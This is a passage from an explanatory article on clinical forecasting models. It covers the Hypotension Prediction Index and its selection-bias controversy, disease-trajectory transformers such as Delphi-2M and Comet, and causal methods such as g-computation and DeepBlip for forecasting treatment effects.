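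A fair test would compare a pretrained model with repeating the last value and with a small linear model trained on the hospital's own records. The linear model would be harder to beat. On the data that Nie and colleagues used, its error was 0.380, and the best trained network only reduced that to 0.376. Pretraining may help more in a small unit that has too few patients to fit even a linear model well. A separate test of calibration would be needed to show whether the ranges around the pretrained model's forecasts are reliable.

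### Warnings derived from forecasts

The risk score that Nie and colleagues derived from their forecasts had a lower AUROC than all four models trained directly on the deterioration label, which included a neural network, logistic regression and boosted trees. When each method flagged 5% of the time windows, the forecast-based score caught 10% of the windows that came before a deterioration, and logistic regression caught 20%.

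Counting by patient makes the score look better. At the same 5% limit, the score flagged at least one window for 32% of the patients who deteriorated, with a median lead time of 17 hours. But patients in the study had about eight windows each, and flagging 5% of windows at random would reach roughly a third of patients with eight windows. The long lead time is also less impressive than it sounds, because the forecasts covered only six hours and at least half of these first warnings came when the deterioration was still far beyond that range.

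When a model is trained to forecast vital signs, its average error depends mostly on typical values and barely on the rare patterns that precede a deterioration, so training may smooth those patterns away. Nie and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast vital signs and predict deterioration together. For now, their results favour predicting deterioration directly if the ward needs only a warning.

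### A straight line as a hypotension alarm

Anaesthetists want warning of hypotension during surgery because it is associated with kidney injury, heart damage and death. One of the simplest possible warnings extends a line through two blood pressure readings:

LepMAP0 = 2 × MAP(−n) − MAP(−2n).

Here MAP(−n) is the latest reading, MAP(−2n) is the reading n minutes before it, and LepMAP0 is the forecast for n minutes after the latest reading. The forecast assumes that the pressure will change by the same amount over the next n minutes as it did between the two readings. If the readings are 80 and then 72 mmHg, the forecast is 2 × 72 − 80 = 64 mmHg, which is below 65, so the rule gives an alert.

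The rule fails when the pressure rises briefly during an overall fall. If the readings are 72 and then 73, the rule forecasts 74 and gives no alert, even if the next reading is 64. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues found that this happens often (*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, 2025). With readings one minute apart, the rule missed more than half of hypotensive events. With readings five minutes apart, it missed 96%, and only about 0.3% of its alerts were correct.

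### How the Hypotension Prediction Index works

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), which Edwards Lifesciences developed for its bedside monitors, uses the average arterial pressure and the shape of the pressure wave that each heartbeat produces. Features of the wave, such as its steepness and area, may change before the average pressure falls. The developers started with 3,022 features and more than 2.6 million combinations of them. They selected 23 and fitted a logistic regression that turns them into a score from 0 to 100. The monitor sounds an alert when the score reaches 85. If the score stays there for 40 seconds, the monitor displays a message suggesting that the anaesthetist act.

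Hatib and colleagues published the first results for HPI in 2018. In patients from outside the development data, it had an AUROC of 0.95 five minutes before hypotension. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* (2022) also lists a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87% at 15 minutes. Hatib and colleagues compared HPI with the recent change in MAP, which proved a weak predictor. They did not report how well the current MAP, which anaesthetists can already see on the monitor, would have predicted hypotension.

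### The selection bias

In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) questioned the original HPI results. At one threshold, HPI appeared to predict more than 60% of hypotensive events with a specificity of about 100%, meaning almost no false alarms. They doubted that any model could be this accurate, because blood pressure in surgery depends on bleeding, drugs and what the surgeon does next.

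They traced the result to the way the developers had chosen their examples. For hypotension, the developers took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before the MAP fell below 65 for at least a minute, whatever the value of that earlier reading. For the absence of hypotension, they took the reading in the middle of a 30-minute stretch in which the MAP stayed above 75. A patient whose MAP stayed at 72 for half an hour and never fell further was in neither group. As a result, every reading below 75 in the data came before hypotension.

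Suppose 100 readings come before hypotension and 900 do not. MAP is below 75 in 70 of the first group and 270 of the second, so an alarm at 75 has a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 70% and a PPV of 21%. If a researcher deletes the 270 readings that would have been false alarms, specificity and PPV both rise to 100% and sensitivity stays at 70%, even though the alarm has not changed.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen showed the same effect in a simulation, though they had no access to the HPI formula and could not prove that the effect explains all of HPI's reported accuracy. Stronger support comes from a study they cite by Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues. In that study, the straight-line forecast had an AUROC of 0.93 for hypotension two minutes ahead when the HPI selection rule was applied, but was no better than the current MAP without it. A high AUROC under this rule therefore cannot establish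 that a more complex method predicts well.

The bias may also have damaged the model itself. In the training data, hypotension always followed a MAP below 75, so the other features could only worsen predictions in that range. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected that HPI had become little more than the current MAP on a different scale.

Later validation studies did not settle the matter. Six of the eight reviewed either used the same selection or produced a curve with the same odd shape. One study that avoided the problem found an AUROC of 0.768, but it had only 77 hypotensive events. Even without the bias, choosing events first and then looking backwards leaves out most of the scores an anaesthetist sees. It also sets the share of events artificially, so the resulting PPVs have no clinical meaning. Published PPVs ranged from 12.6% to 93.2%.

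### The replies

The developers defended the missing zone in their original paper. They argued that a false alarm before a MAP between 65 and 75 is not important and might even help by prompting early care. This is reasonable for a patient whose MAP drifts to 66, but less so for one whose MAP stays at 74 and who receives a drug because of the alarm.

Supporters later reanalysed the data. Davies, Sessler and Jian (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, compared the original method with one that starts from each score and looks at what follows. A conference report of the work, *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (2024), had ten authors, four of whom worked for Edwards. It describes data from nine earlier studies and acknowledges that the original validation excluded a grey zone.

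Other studies that looked forwards have also reported high accuracy. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.95 in intensive care patients with COVID-19. The best threshold was 90, compared with 22 to 41 in earlier studies, and the paper suggests that the different type of analysis may explain the difference. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension in Spontaneously Breathing* (2024) found an AUROC of 0.94 in 282 patients who were breathing without a ventilator.

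These results are evidence against the criticism that HPI predicts poorly. However, the current MAP also predicts hypotension well, because a patient at 70 mmHg is already closer to the threshold of 65 than a patient at 90, so critics question what HPI adds. *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor*, a position paper, argues that HPI needs new validation or complete redevelopment to offer more than a free MAP alarm set at 70 to 75 mmHg. The paper also discusses an erratum that retracted the main conclusion of one HPI validation study.

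### HPI against a plain pressure limit

Two studies have since made that comparison directly. *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) covered 100 patients having moderate- to high-risk surgery. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, HPI had an AUROC of 0.89 and the current MAP had 0.88. Extrapolating MAP in a straight line gave 0.85, and the recent change in MAP, which the original HPI paper used as its comparison, gave only 0.66. An alarm at a MAP of 73 mmHg agreed with the HPI alarm 97% of the time. PPV was 32% for HPI and 33% for a MAP limit of 72 mmHg.

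Rellum and colleagues used data from 91 patients at a Dutch hospital. The patients had 448 hypotensive events during 21,109 minutes of recording. The anaesthetists could not see the HPI scores, so the scores did not affect treatment. An alert counted as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

| Alert | PPV | Events missed | Average warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HPI of 85 or more, at once | 30.6% | 1.1% | 2.4 minutes |
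| HPI of 85 or more for 40 seconds | 55.6% | 1.1% | 2.6 minutes |
| MAP below 72, at once | 27.3% | 0.8% | 2.2 minutes |
| MAP below 72 for 40 seconds | 50.2% | 0.5% | No difference from 40-second HPI alert |
| MAP below 75, at once | 20.5% | 3.0% | 3.5 minutes |

As sold, HPI displays an on-screen message that is right more than half the time, while an ordinary MAP alarm is right about a quarter of the time. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the 40-second wait, which filters out brief dips. When MAP alerts also had to last 40 seconds, the gap was about five percentage points, and Rellum and colleagues judged the two similar.

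They still see some evidence that HPI uses more than MAP, because the same score can occur at different MAP values. They also object to testing it at a fixed moment before hypotension, since the warning signs build up gradually. They point out that the 40-second MAP alarm is so far theoretical, because current monitors do not offer it and nobody has tested it on patients. The average warning of under three minutes is long enough to give an intravenous drug, but much shorter than the 15 minutes originally claimed.

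### The trials

A forecast that adds little to the current MAP could still help patients if it prompts anaesthetists to act sooner. In a Dutch trial of 60 patients in 2020 and a Greek trial of 99 in 2021, the groups with HPI had less hypotension. In the Greek trial, the HPI group also spent more time with high blood pressure, a possible sign of overtreatment. A larger trial of 214 patients found no reduction in hypotension. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* lists possible reasons: the warning time was short, the treatment instructions were complex, and some anaesthetists ignored the alerts.

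The largest trial measured whether patients came to harm. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomised 917 patients at 28 hospitals between October 2022 and February 2024. In the HPI group, a score above 80 triggered fluids or drugs to support the circulation. The other group received their hospital's usual care.

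Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred within seven days in 6.1% of the HPI group and 7.0% of the usual care group. The risk ratio was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.49, which includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Any complication occurred in 31.9% of the HPI group and 29.7% of the usual care group. Five patients in the HPI group and four in the usual care group died within 30 days, and the median hospital stay was six days in both groups.

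*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of eight trials with 1,534 patients, by several of the same researchers. It found no clear effect on complications, deaths or length of stay. The effect on kidney injury was also unclear, with an odds ratio of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.13). When the researchers left out the 917-patient trial, the odds ratio rose to 1.22 (0.66 to 2.24).

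The meta-analysis found about 20 fewer minutes of hypotension per operation with HPI. That result comes from the seven smaller trials, with 617 patients in total, and the paper rates it at high risk of bias because staff knew which patients had HPI. An anaesthetist who knows that a trial is measuring hypotension may watch blood pressure more closely. Sponsors also helped with the design, analysis or writing of some trials. Four of the meta-analysis's eight authors report receiving fees from Edwards or consulting for it, which makes their cautious conclusion more persuasive.

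Even if the 20-minute difference is real, the forecast may not be the cause. The trials compared usual care with a package of HPI, extra attention and, in most cases, a treatment protocol. A MAP alarm set at 72 mmHg with the same protocol might have worked as well. The meta-analysis recommends trials that compare HPI with a MAP alarm set at a matching level.

### Why less hypotension may not mean fewer injuries

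Many studies link time spent below a MAP of 65 with kidney injury, but this may be partly because frail patients are prone to both. In *Beyond the numbers*, a commentary on the 917-patient trial, da Hora Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026) point out that patients whose pressure falls often have weaker hearts, more inflammation or more complex operations. Each of these can damage the kidneys on its own, and raising blood pressure does not address them.

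The MAP is also an incomplete guide to blood flow in the kidney, because the difference between the pressures in the arteries and veins drives that flow. Suppose a patient has a MAP of 70 and a pressure of 5 in the kidney's veins, a difference of 65. If the surgeon inflates the abdomen with gas and the pressure in the veins rises to 15, the difference drops to 55, but the MAP is still 70 and no alarm sounds. The pressure a kidney needs also varies between people and is higher in those with long-standing high blood pressure.

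Treatment also carries risks. According to da Hora Passos and colleagues, patients in the HPI group of the large trial received more ephedrine and norepinephrine. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure mainly by narrowing blood vessels, which can also change blood flow within the kidney. Some studies of past records have linked higher doses to more kidney injury, although sicker patients need higher doses. The commentary adds that the trial did not report hypotension in detail, so readers cannot tell how much the two groups differed. If the hospitals already controlled blood pressure tightly, HPI could have prevented little additional hypotension.

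The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If hypotension causes a fifth of these kidney injuries and HPI prevents half of the hypotension, the injury rate would fall by a tenth, from 7.0% to 6.3%. A trial would need about 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so the result from 917 patients cannot show that hypotension is harmless.

An earlier trial, INPRESS, aimed for each patient's normal blood pressure and found less organ damage after surgery, which suggests that blood pressure can matter when doctors set individual targets. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues caution in their meta-analysis that the control group was treated only at a very low pressure. The drug treatment also differed. Patients with individual targets received a continuous infusion of norepinephrine, while the control group received separate doses of a drug to raise blood pressure.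 HPI predicts a fall below a MAP of 65 mmHg for every patient, so someone whose kidneys need a MAP of 80 could spend an entire operation below that level without an alert.

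## Forecasting disease months to years ahead

Unlike a blood pressure forecast, which a monitor can check within minutes, a ten-year forecast of heart disease takes ten years to check. Doctors have long made such forecasts with scores for single diseases, such as QRISK3, a British score for heart attack and stroke. Newer models use a person's whole record to forecast hundreds of diseases at once. The main example is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. It estimates the risk of more than 1,000 diseases and can simulate a person's health for up to 20 years.

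### A life as a sequence of dated events

Delphi-2M has the same basic design as the language models behind chatbots, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Instead of pieces of text, Delphi-2M uses diagnoses, each paired with the person's age when it was first recorded. For example, a record might contain asthma at 9, high blood pressure at 51 and type 2 diabetes at 58. The model also takes in sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. The researchers added "no event" markers at random, about one every five years, so that the model can update the risks of someone who has had no new diagnosis for a long time.

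After each entry, the model gives a rate for every disease and for death. It assumes that these rates stay constant until the next entry. If λⱼ is the rate of event j and Λ is the sum of all the rates, then

probability that the next event is j = λⱼ / Λ, and average wait for the next event = 1 / Λ.

Suppose a 60-year-old man has a rate of 0.01 a year for a heart attack, 0.01 for death and 0.48 for all other events combined. The total is 0.5 a year, so his next event comes after two years on average and has a 2% chance of being a heart attack.

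His ten-year risk also depends on what happens during those years. For example, a diagnosis of diabetes at 62 would raise his rate of heart attack from then on. The software therefore simulates one possible future for him. It draws an event and a waiting time at random from his current rates, adds them to his record and recalculates every rate. It repeats these steps until he dies in the simulation or the forecast period ends.

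### Counting sampled futures

If the software samples 1,000 futures and 83 of them contain a heart attack within ten years, the estimated risk is 8.3%. The standard error is √(0.083 × 0.917 / 1,000), or 0.87 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8.3% ± 1.7 points. Halving that error would take four times as many futures.

The interval covers only the randomness of the sampling, not errors in the model. If heart attacks have become rarer since the training data were collected and the man's true risk is 5%, simulating a million futures would shrink the margin of error to 0.05 points but still give a risk of about 8.3%. Detecting that mistake requires checking the model's calibration against what happened to real patients.

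Published models often use far fewer futures. *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes ETHOS, a model trained on one Boston hospital's records, including laboratory results and drugs as well as diagnoses. ETHOS samples 20 futures per patient, so its risk estimates can only be multiples of 5%. If the model's underlying risk of death for a patient is 2%, the estimate will be zero about two times in three. ETHOS still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.921 for death in hospital and 0.749 for readmission within 30 days. But these results are weak evidence about forecasts years ahead, because the outcomes are only days or weeks away.

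Epic's Comet (originally CoMET, for Cosmos Medical Event Transformer) is much larger. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained it on 90% of a dataset of 118 million patients. To predict new diseases within two years, they sampled 60 futures per patient. Five heart attacks in 60 futures would also give 8.3%, but with an error of about 7 percentage points either way. Fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each disease, so a typical patient would have the disease in one future or none. Accuracy on these tasks improved with more futures.

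### Accuracy by horizon

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that follows about 500,000 British volunteers.

| Test of Delphi-2M | People | Average AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Next diagnosis, UK | 100,639 | 0.76 |
| Diagnosis ten years later, UK | 100,639 | 0.70 |
| Fixed date, diagnoses one to two years later, UK | 471,057 | 0.69 |
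| Fixed date, diagnoses one to two years later, Denmark | 1.93 million | 0.67 |

The first two tests start from people who developed a disease and look back at what the model predicted. The last two start from a fixed date and look forward, as a doctor would have to. The AUROC was slightly lower when looking forward one to two years than when looking back ten years, so the ten-year figure may overstate how well the model performs.

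The Danish result is encouraging because the researchers did not retrain the model and had no Danish data on weight, smoking or drinking. However, it only supports forecasts of one to two years. For longer horizons, they simulated one future from age 60 for each of about 63,600 UK participants. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, and after 20 years fewer than 14% were. Predictions from age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time. The simulations were far more accurate for the group as a whole, with disease rates at ages 70 to 75 that closely matched the real ones.

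Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in performance at longer horizons in *DT-Transformer*, which applies the Delphi design to 1.7 million patients of an American health system with 11 hospitals. The median AUROC was 0.871 for the next diagnosis, but these diagnoses typically came only 42 days later, and many were probably part of the same illness. At three years, the AUROC was just above 0.70, compared with about 0.65 for age and sex alone.

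They also gave Delphi-2M records up to the end of 2022 and asked it to predict new diagnoses in 2024. The median AUROC was 0.713, and the model predicted 80% of diseases better than age and sex did. For cancers, its average AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.657 against 0.641. For death, age and sex did better than the model, at 0.716 against 0.693. The model's AUROC for death as the next event was 0.97, probably because many people receive a grave diagnosis shortly before they die. A one-year gap removes most of the benefit of those late diagnoses.

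### Comparison with established scores

Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease about as well as QRISK3 and other standard scores, and dementia about as well as a dedicated dementia score. It predicted death better than two indices that add up a patient's existing illnesses. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which doctors also use to diagnose the disease.

These comparisons covered horizons of up to 24 months, whereas QRISK3 estimates risk over ten years. They also used UK Biobank participants, most of whom had supplied Delphi-2M's training data. Both choices probably favoured Delphi-2M, so its main advantage for heart disease is that it also covers many other diseases. More kinds of data might improve such models. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026) reports on one that adds genetics to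 the health record.

Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with models trained for one disease each, mostly boosted trees, and the results depended on the measure. Comet had the lower AUROC for five of six new diseases, including heart attack (0.801 against 0.852). But it had the higher area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across different levels of sensitivity, for all six (0.092 against 0.063 for heart attack). The small number of futures simulated for each patient may explain this. Patients with several simulated heart attacks stand out, but most of the others have none, so the model cannot rank them against each other.

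### What long records leave out

UK Biobank's volunteers are wealthier, better educated and more likely to be white than the British population, so disease rates learned from them may be too low for a poorer district. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment and too few of the cancers that kill quickly. The data also include little follow-up after age 80, and Shmatko and colleagues do not consider the model reliable beyond that age. A good AUROC in another country does not rule out inaccurate disease rates, because AUROC does not measure calibration.

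A record also shows when a doctor diagnosed a disease, not when it began. Someone who avoids doctors can have diabetes for years without it appearing in their record. In UK Biobank, hospital records were missing for some people and periods, and Delphi-2M learned the pattern of these gaps. For diseases found only in hospital records, it predicted rates that were on average ten times higher in people who had other hospital records. Some of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute part of it to how the project assembled its data. Long-range forecasts can also reflect what clinicians already suspect. Comet flagged many patients with liver and pancreatic diseases weeks before diagnosis, but Waxler and colleagues could not tell whether it was responding to tests that doctors had already begun.

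Death is a competing event, because a person who dies of a stroke cannot later develop dementia. Suppose an 85-year-old has a yearly rate of 0.05 for dementia and 0.10 for death. Ignoring death gives a ten-year dementia risk of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Accounting for it gives (0.05 / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−1.5)), or 26%. Delphi-2M simulates death along with the diseases. The published list of Comet's event types does not include death, so a simulated patient could develop dementia after a real one would have died. Leaving out death matters little for most patients over two years, but over ten it could greatly inflate the predicted risks for older people.

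Patients also drop out of the data when they move or change hospitals. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of developing a disease, but 200 of them leave before anyone can record it. A team that counts the leavers as healthy will find a risk of 8%. Survival analysis avoids this error by counting each person only for the time they were under observation. Waxler and colleagues did not explicitly account for such losses in Comet's tests. When they checked its forecasts of how often patients would need care over a year, they included only patients with a visit after that year, which left out everyone who died during it.

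Treatments also change. A model can learn ten-year risks only from patients whose records go back at least ten years, and many of those patients received older treatments. If a new drug has since halved heart attacks among people with diabetes, the model will overestimate their risk. Comet's main tests could not detect this problem because the researchers split patients at random, so the test patients came from the same years as the training patients.

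### Screening, prevention and planning

Health planners have the strongest case for using these forecasts, because they only need to know how many people in a region will have dementia. Random errors about individuals largely cancel out in a total, but a bias that affects everyone does not. Shmatko and colleagues also suggest using Delphi-2M to find people whose risk justifies screening before the usual age. According to Nature Asia (2025), they advise against using it directly for medical decisions without further validation. A high risk can prompt a conversation about smoking or blood pressure, but a forecast that assumes usual care does not show how much any treatment would help.

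Screening has the same problem with false positives as sepsis alerts, and the diseases are often much rarer. If 100 people in a group of 100,000 will develop pancreatic cancer within five years, a model with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 60 of them and 4,995 others. About 84 people would need scans or other tests for each future case the model flagged.

*External Validation of Epic* (2026) tested Epic's 12-month forecast of opioid addiction or overdose, a score already on the market, on about 705,000 patients in three health systems. The AUROC was 0.815, which the paper calls excellent. But the score flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had the outcome (a sensitivity of 8%), and only 7% of the patients it flagged had the outcome (the PPV).

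A true positive can still harm a patient through overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. If a model flags an 82-year-old man as high risk and tests then find a slow-growing prostate cancer, he may have surgery for a tumour he would not have lived long enough to notice. Overdiagnosis becomes more likely with age because older patients are more likely to die of something else first. It can also make the model look better than it is, because doctors test flagged patients more and so find more cancers among them, which then count as correct forecasts.

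Some people would learn of a risk that they can do little about. Telling a healthy 55-year-old that her risk of dementia is twice the average may cause years of worry without changing her care. If the average is 1%, she still has a 98% chance of not developing it over the forecast period. A clinic should therefore decide what it will offer at each level of risk before it calculates anyone's score, and ask patients whether they want to know theirs.

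### Prospective tests in 2026

Researchers use the word "prospective" for different study designs. Zhu and colleagues call their test on 2024 diagnoses prospective, but they ran it on existing records, and no doctor or patient saw a forecast. Epic has renamed Comet as Curiosity and promises to evaluate it separately for each use before it enters daily care. Twenty health care organisations were validating it in August 2026, and Epic planned to release it inside its records software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

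Researchers are also prospectively testing a model that uses routine records and laboratory data to estimate pancreatic cancer risk up to five years ahead, as O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI model may predict pancreatic cancer risk*. Survival counted from diagnosis can be a misleading measure of the benefit of finding this cancer early. The case for early detection seems strong because about 44% of American patients survive five years if the cancer has not spread, against 3% if it has reached distant organs. But if a patient who would have been diagnosed at 69 and died at 70 is instead diagnosed at 64 because of a forecast, she becomes a five-year survivor even if she still dies at 70. To avoid this problem, a trial would have to compare deaths from pancreatic cancer among everyone offered the forecast with those in a similar group not offered it.

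## Forecasting how a patient will respond to treatment

Models that forecast vital signs or diseases estimate what will happen if staff treat the patient as they usually do. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen with and without it. Researchers call forecasts of these two outcomes counterfactual, because at most one of the outcomes can occur.

The woman on the surgical ward has a systolic pressure of 108 mmHg. A usual-care forecast might put it at 115 in an hour, because about four in five patients like her get fluid. The counterfactual forecasts might be 117 with 250 ml of fluid and 106 without it. To decide whether to give fluid, the doctor needs the 11 mmHg difference between these two, which the usual-care forecast doesn't provide.

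Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2025), in *DeepBlip*, write the quantity to estimate as

effect = E[Y(a) − Y(b) | H].

H is the patient's history, Y(a) and Y(b) are the outcomes under treatment plans a and b, and E is the average over patients with that history.

### How a helpful drug can look harmful

In this invented example, doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest of 1,000 patients.

| Illness | Got the drug | Died | No drug | Died |
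|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 6 (6%) | 500 | 40 (8%) |
| All | 400 | 96 (24%) | 600 | 80 (13%) |

The drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter in both groups, yet 24% of the patients who got it died, against 13% of the others. Severity is a confounder because it affects both whether patients get the drug and whether they die. A model that learned only from the bottom row could still make good forecasts under usual care, where patients who get the drug are more likely to die. But if a doctor used it to choose a treatment, its forecasts would favour withholding a drug that works.

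One remedy is to weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they got. Severely ill patients had a 75% chance of getting the drug, so each one who got it counts as 1.33 patients. Mildly ill patients had a one-in-six chance, so each one who got it counts as six. With these weights, the treated group counts as 1,000 patients, with 156 deaths. The same calculation for patients without the drug gives 208 deaths, so the drug lowers the risk of death from 20.8% to 15.6%, which is the correct reduction of a quarter.

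The other remedy is simulation. An analyst estimates the risk of death with the drug at each level of severity, then applies those risks to all 1,000 patients. This again gives 156 deaths (30% of 400 plus 6% of 600). The two methods agree exactly here because the table has a single confounder and no estimation error.

### Confounding that changes over time

Doctors in intensive care adjust drug doses for days, and each dose changes the measurements that guide the next one. Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg at 10:00 and a doctor starts norepinephrine. By 11:00 the drug has raised the pressure to 70, so the doctor keeps the dose the same.

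An ordinary regression gives a biased estimate whether or not it adjusts for the patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) at 11:00. Adjusting means comparing only patients with the same MAP at that time, which hides the benefit of the first dose because the dose worked by raising MAP. Leaving the reading out brings back the confounding, because patients whose pressure stayed low got more of the drug and were more likely to die.

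Weighting avoids both problems because it uses the 11:00 reading only to estimate how likely the second decision was. But each decision multiplies the patient's weight by one over the probability of the doctor's choice. If that probability was 80% at each of 24 hourly decisions, the patient's weight is 1 / 0.8²⁴, or about 212. A few patients with unusual treatment can then dominate the result, and Ma and colleagues warn that weighting becomes unstable over long periods.

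The simulation method is called g-computation. A model learns to predict the next hour's measurements from the patient's history and treatment. The analyst then chooses a treatment plan and simulates it hour by hour, drawing each hour's values from the model and adding them to the history. Averaging many runs gives the expected outcome. Delphi-2M samples futures in much the same way, but in g-computation the analyst sets the treatment instead of having the model predict what doctors would do.

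Both methods depend on three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that the recorded treatment would produce. This fails if "norepinephrine started" covers very different doses.
- **Overlap.** Every option had some chance of being used, whatever the patient's history. If doctors gave norepinephrine to everyone with a MAP below 50, the records contain no information about such patients without it.
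- **No unmeasured confounding.** The record includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If a doctor raises the dose because a patient's skin looks mottled and nobody writes that down, neither method can adjust for it.

An analyst can check the records for gaps in overlap, but cannot use them to prove that no confounder is missing.

### From the first neural networks to the methods of 2026

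*CAETC* (2026) traces g-computation to James Robins's work in 1986 and the weighting method to a 2000 paper by Robins and colleagues. Early versions used simple statistical models that could not handle many changing measurements at once, so researchers later replaced those models with neural networks.

Counterfactual recurrent networks (2019) and the Causal Transformer (2022) instead aim to make treated and untreated patients look alike. They compress the patient's history into a summary from which a second network cannot predict the next treatment. The Causal Transformer builds its summary from three linked transformers, one each for measurements, treatments and outcomes, according to *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025).

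Ma and colleagues argue that this does not properly adjust for confounding and may even add bias. The problem may arise because, as in the table of 1,000 patients, severity predicts who gets the drug. A summary that hides the treatment must then also hide much of the severity, which the model needs to predict death.

G-Net (2021) is a neural version of g-computation. It can evaluate fixed treatment plans and also rules that respond to the patient, such as raising the dose whenever the MAP is below 65. Its weakness is that it must model every measurement at every step.

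DeepBlip avoids simulating the whole course of the illness by estimating a separate contribution from each decision:

effect = ψ₀(a₀ − b₀) + ψ₁(a₁ − b₁) + … 

Here a and b are the doses under the two plans at each step, and ψ is the effect of one unit given at that step on the final outcome. If one unit raises the final MAP by 1 mmHg when given in the first hour, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, then giving a unit in the first and third hours raises it by 5 mmHg compared with giving none. To estimate these effects, the model first predicts the usual dose and outcome for a patient with that history, then estimates how departures from the usual dose relate to departures from the expected outcome.

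A doctor could compare new plans without running a simulation for each. In this simple form, the effects of separate doses add up, although the paper describes an extension for doses that interact. Ma and colleagues call the estimates unbiased, but that depends on the three assumptions holding, and improving the network does not ensure that they do.

*Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation* (Chen and Gan, 2026) addresses a source of error in a version of g-computation that works backwards from the final outcome. Each step learns from the predictions of the step after it, so an error near the end spreads to earlier steps. The paper's method corrects each set of predictions before passing it back, and it had less bias and variance than similar methods in the paper's experiments.

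Measuring the uncertainty of these forecasts remains a problem. *A plug-in estimator of the non-iterative conditional expectation g-formula* (2026) uses recurrent networks to run the simulation, but has no theory for calculating how far off its estimates might be. The usual alternative is to repeat the analysis on many resampled datasets, which would mean retraining several networks each time. Without a reliable range of error, a doctor cannot tell a predicted benefit of 5 mmHg from no benefit. The estimate itself may be no better than assuming no effect, as in the tests by Li and colleagues.

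### Language models that forecast treated patients

*Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins* (Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, 2025) presents DT-GPT, a 7-billion-parameter language model further trained on patient records written as text. The paper describes the model's forecasts as a step towards "digital twins", virtual copies of patients that could help doctors select treatments. However, DT-GPT makes usual-care forecasts, which means it learns what happened to patients under the treatment they received and does not adjust for why they received it.

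In the lung cancer test, DT-GPT was given the records of patients starting a new treatment and forecast six blood values for up to 13 weeks. Treatment was the input it most often listed as important. It forecast higher haemoglobin for patients on immunotherapy than for those on chemotherapy, as in the real data. Part of that difference is a known effect of chemotherapy on bone marrow, but the two groups may also have differed before treatment. If a doctor replaced "chemotherapy" with "immunotherapy" in a patient's record, the new forecast would reflect both the drug's effect and the characteristics of the patients who usually get it.

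DT-GPT was slightly more accurate than the other models at forecasting how patients would do under usual care. Its average error was 3.4% lower than that of the next best model for 16,496 lung cancer patients, 1.3% lower for 35,131 intensive care patients and 1.8% lower for 1,140 people in an Alzheimer's study. The next best model for the lung cancer and intensive care patients was a set of boosted trees.

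DT-GPT did badly on some of the events that matter most. Its AUROC for critically low haemoglobin was 0.506, close to random guessing. For high white cell counts, its AUROC was 0.578, lower than the 0.616 from simply repeating the patient's last value. DT-GPT averages 30 simulated futures for each patient, which can smooth out a sudden fall. Using only the most accurate simulation for each patient would have cut the error by 26%, but choosing it requires knowing the outcome.

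### Learning a treatment policy from records

Offline reinforcement learning goes a step further and searches past records for the best treatment policy, a rule that chooses a treatment for each patient state. It gives a reward for good outcomes, such as 100 points if the patient survives. It then works backwards to score each action:

value of an action now = immediate reward + γ × value of the best action at the next step.

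The discount γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The algorithm repeats this calculation over thousands of records to assign credit for a patient's survival to the earlier doses.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure, such as norepinephrine) for patients with sepsis. The paper grouped each patient's data into four-hour windows, as did most later work. According to *From Average to Individual*, a critical care newsletter, critics warned that the system could harm patients if hospitals used it.

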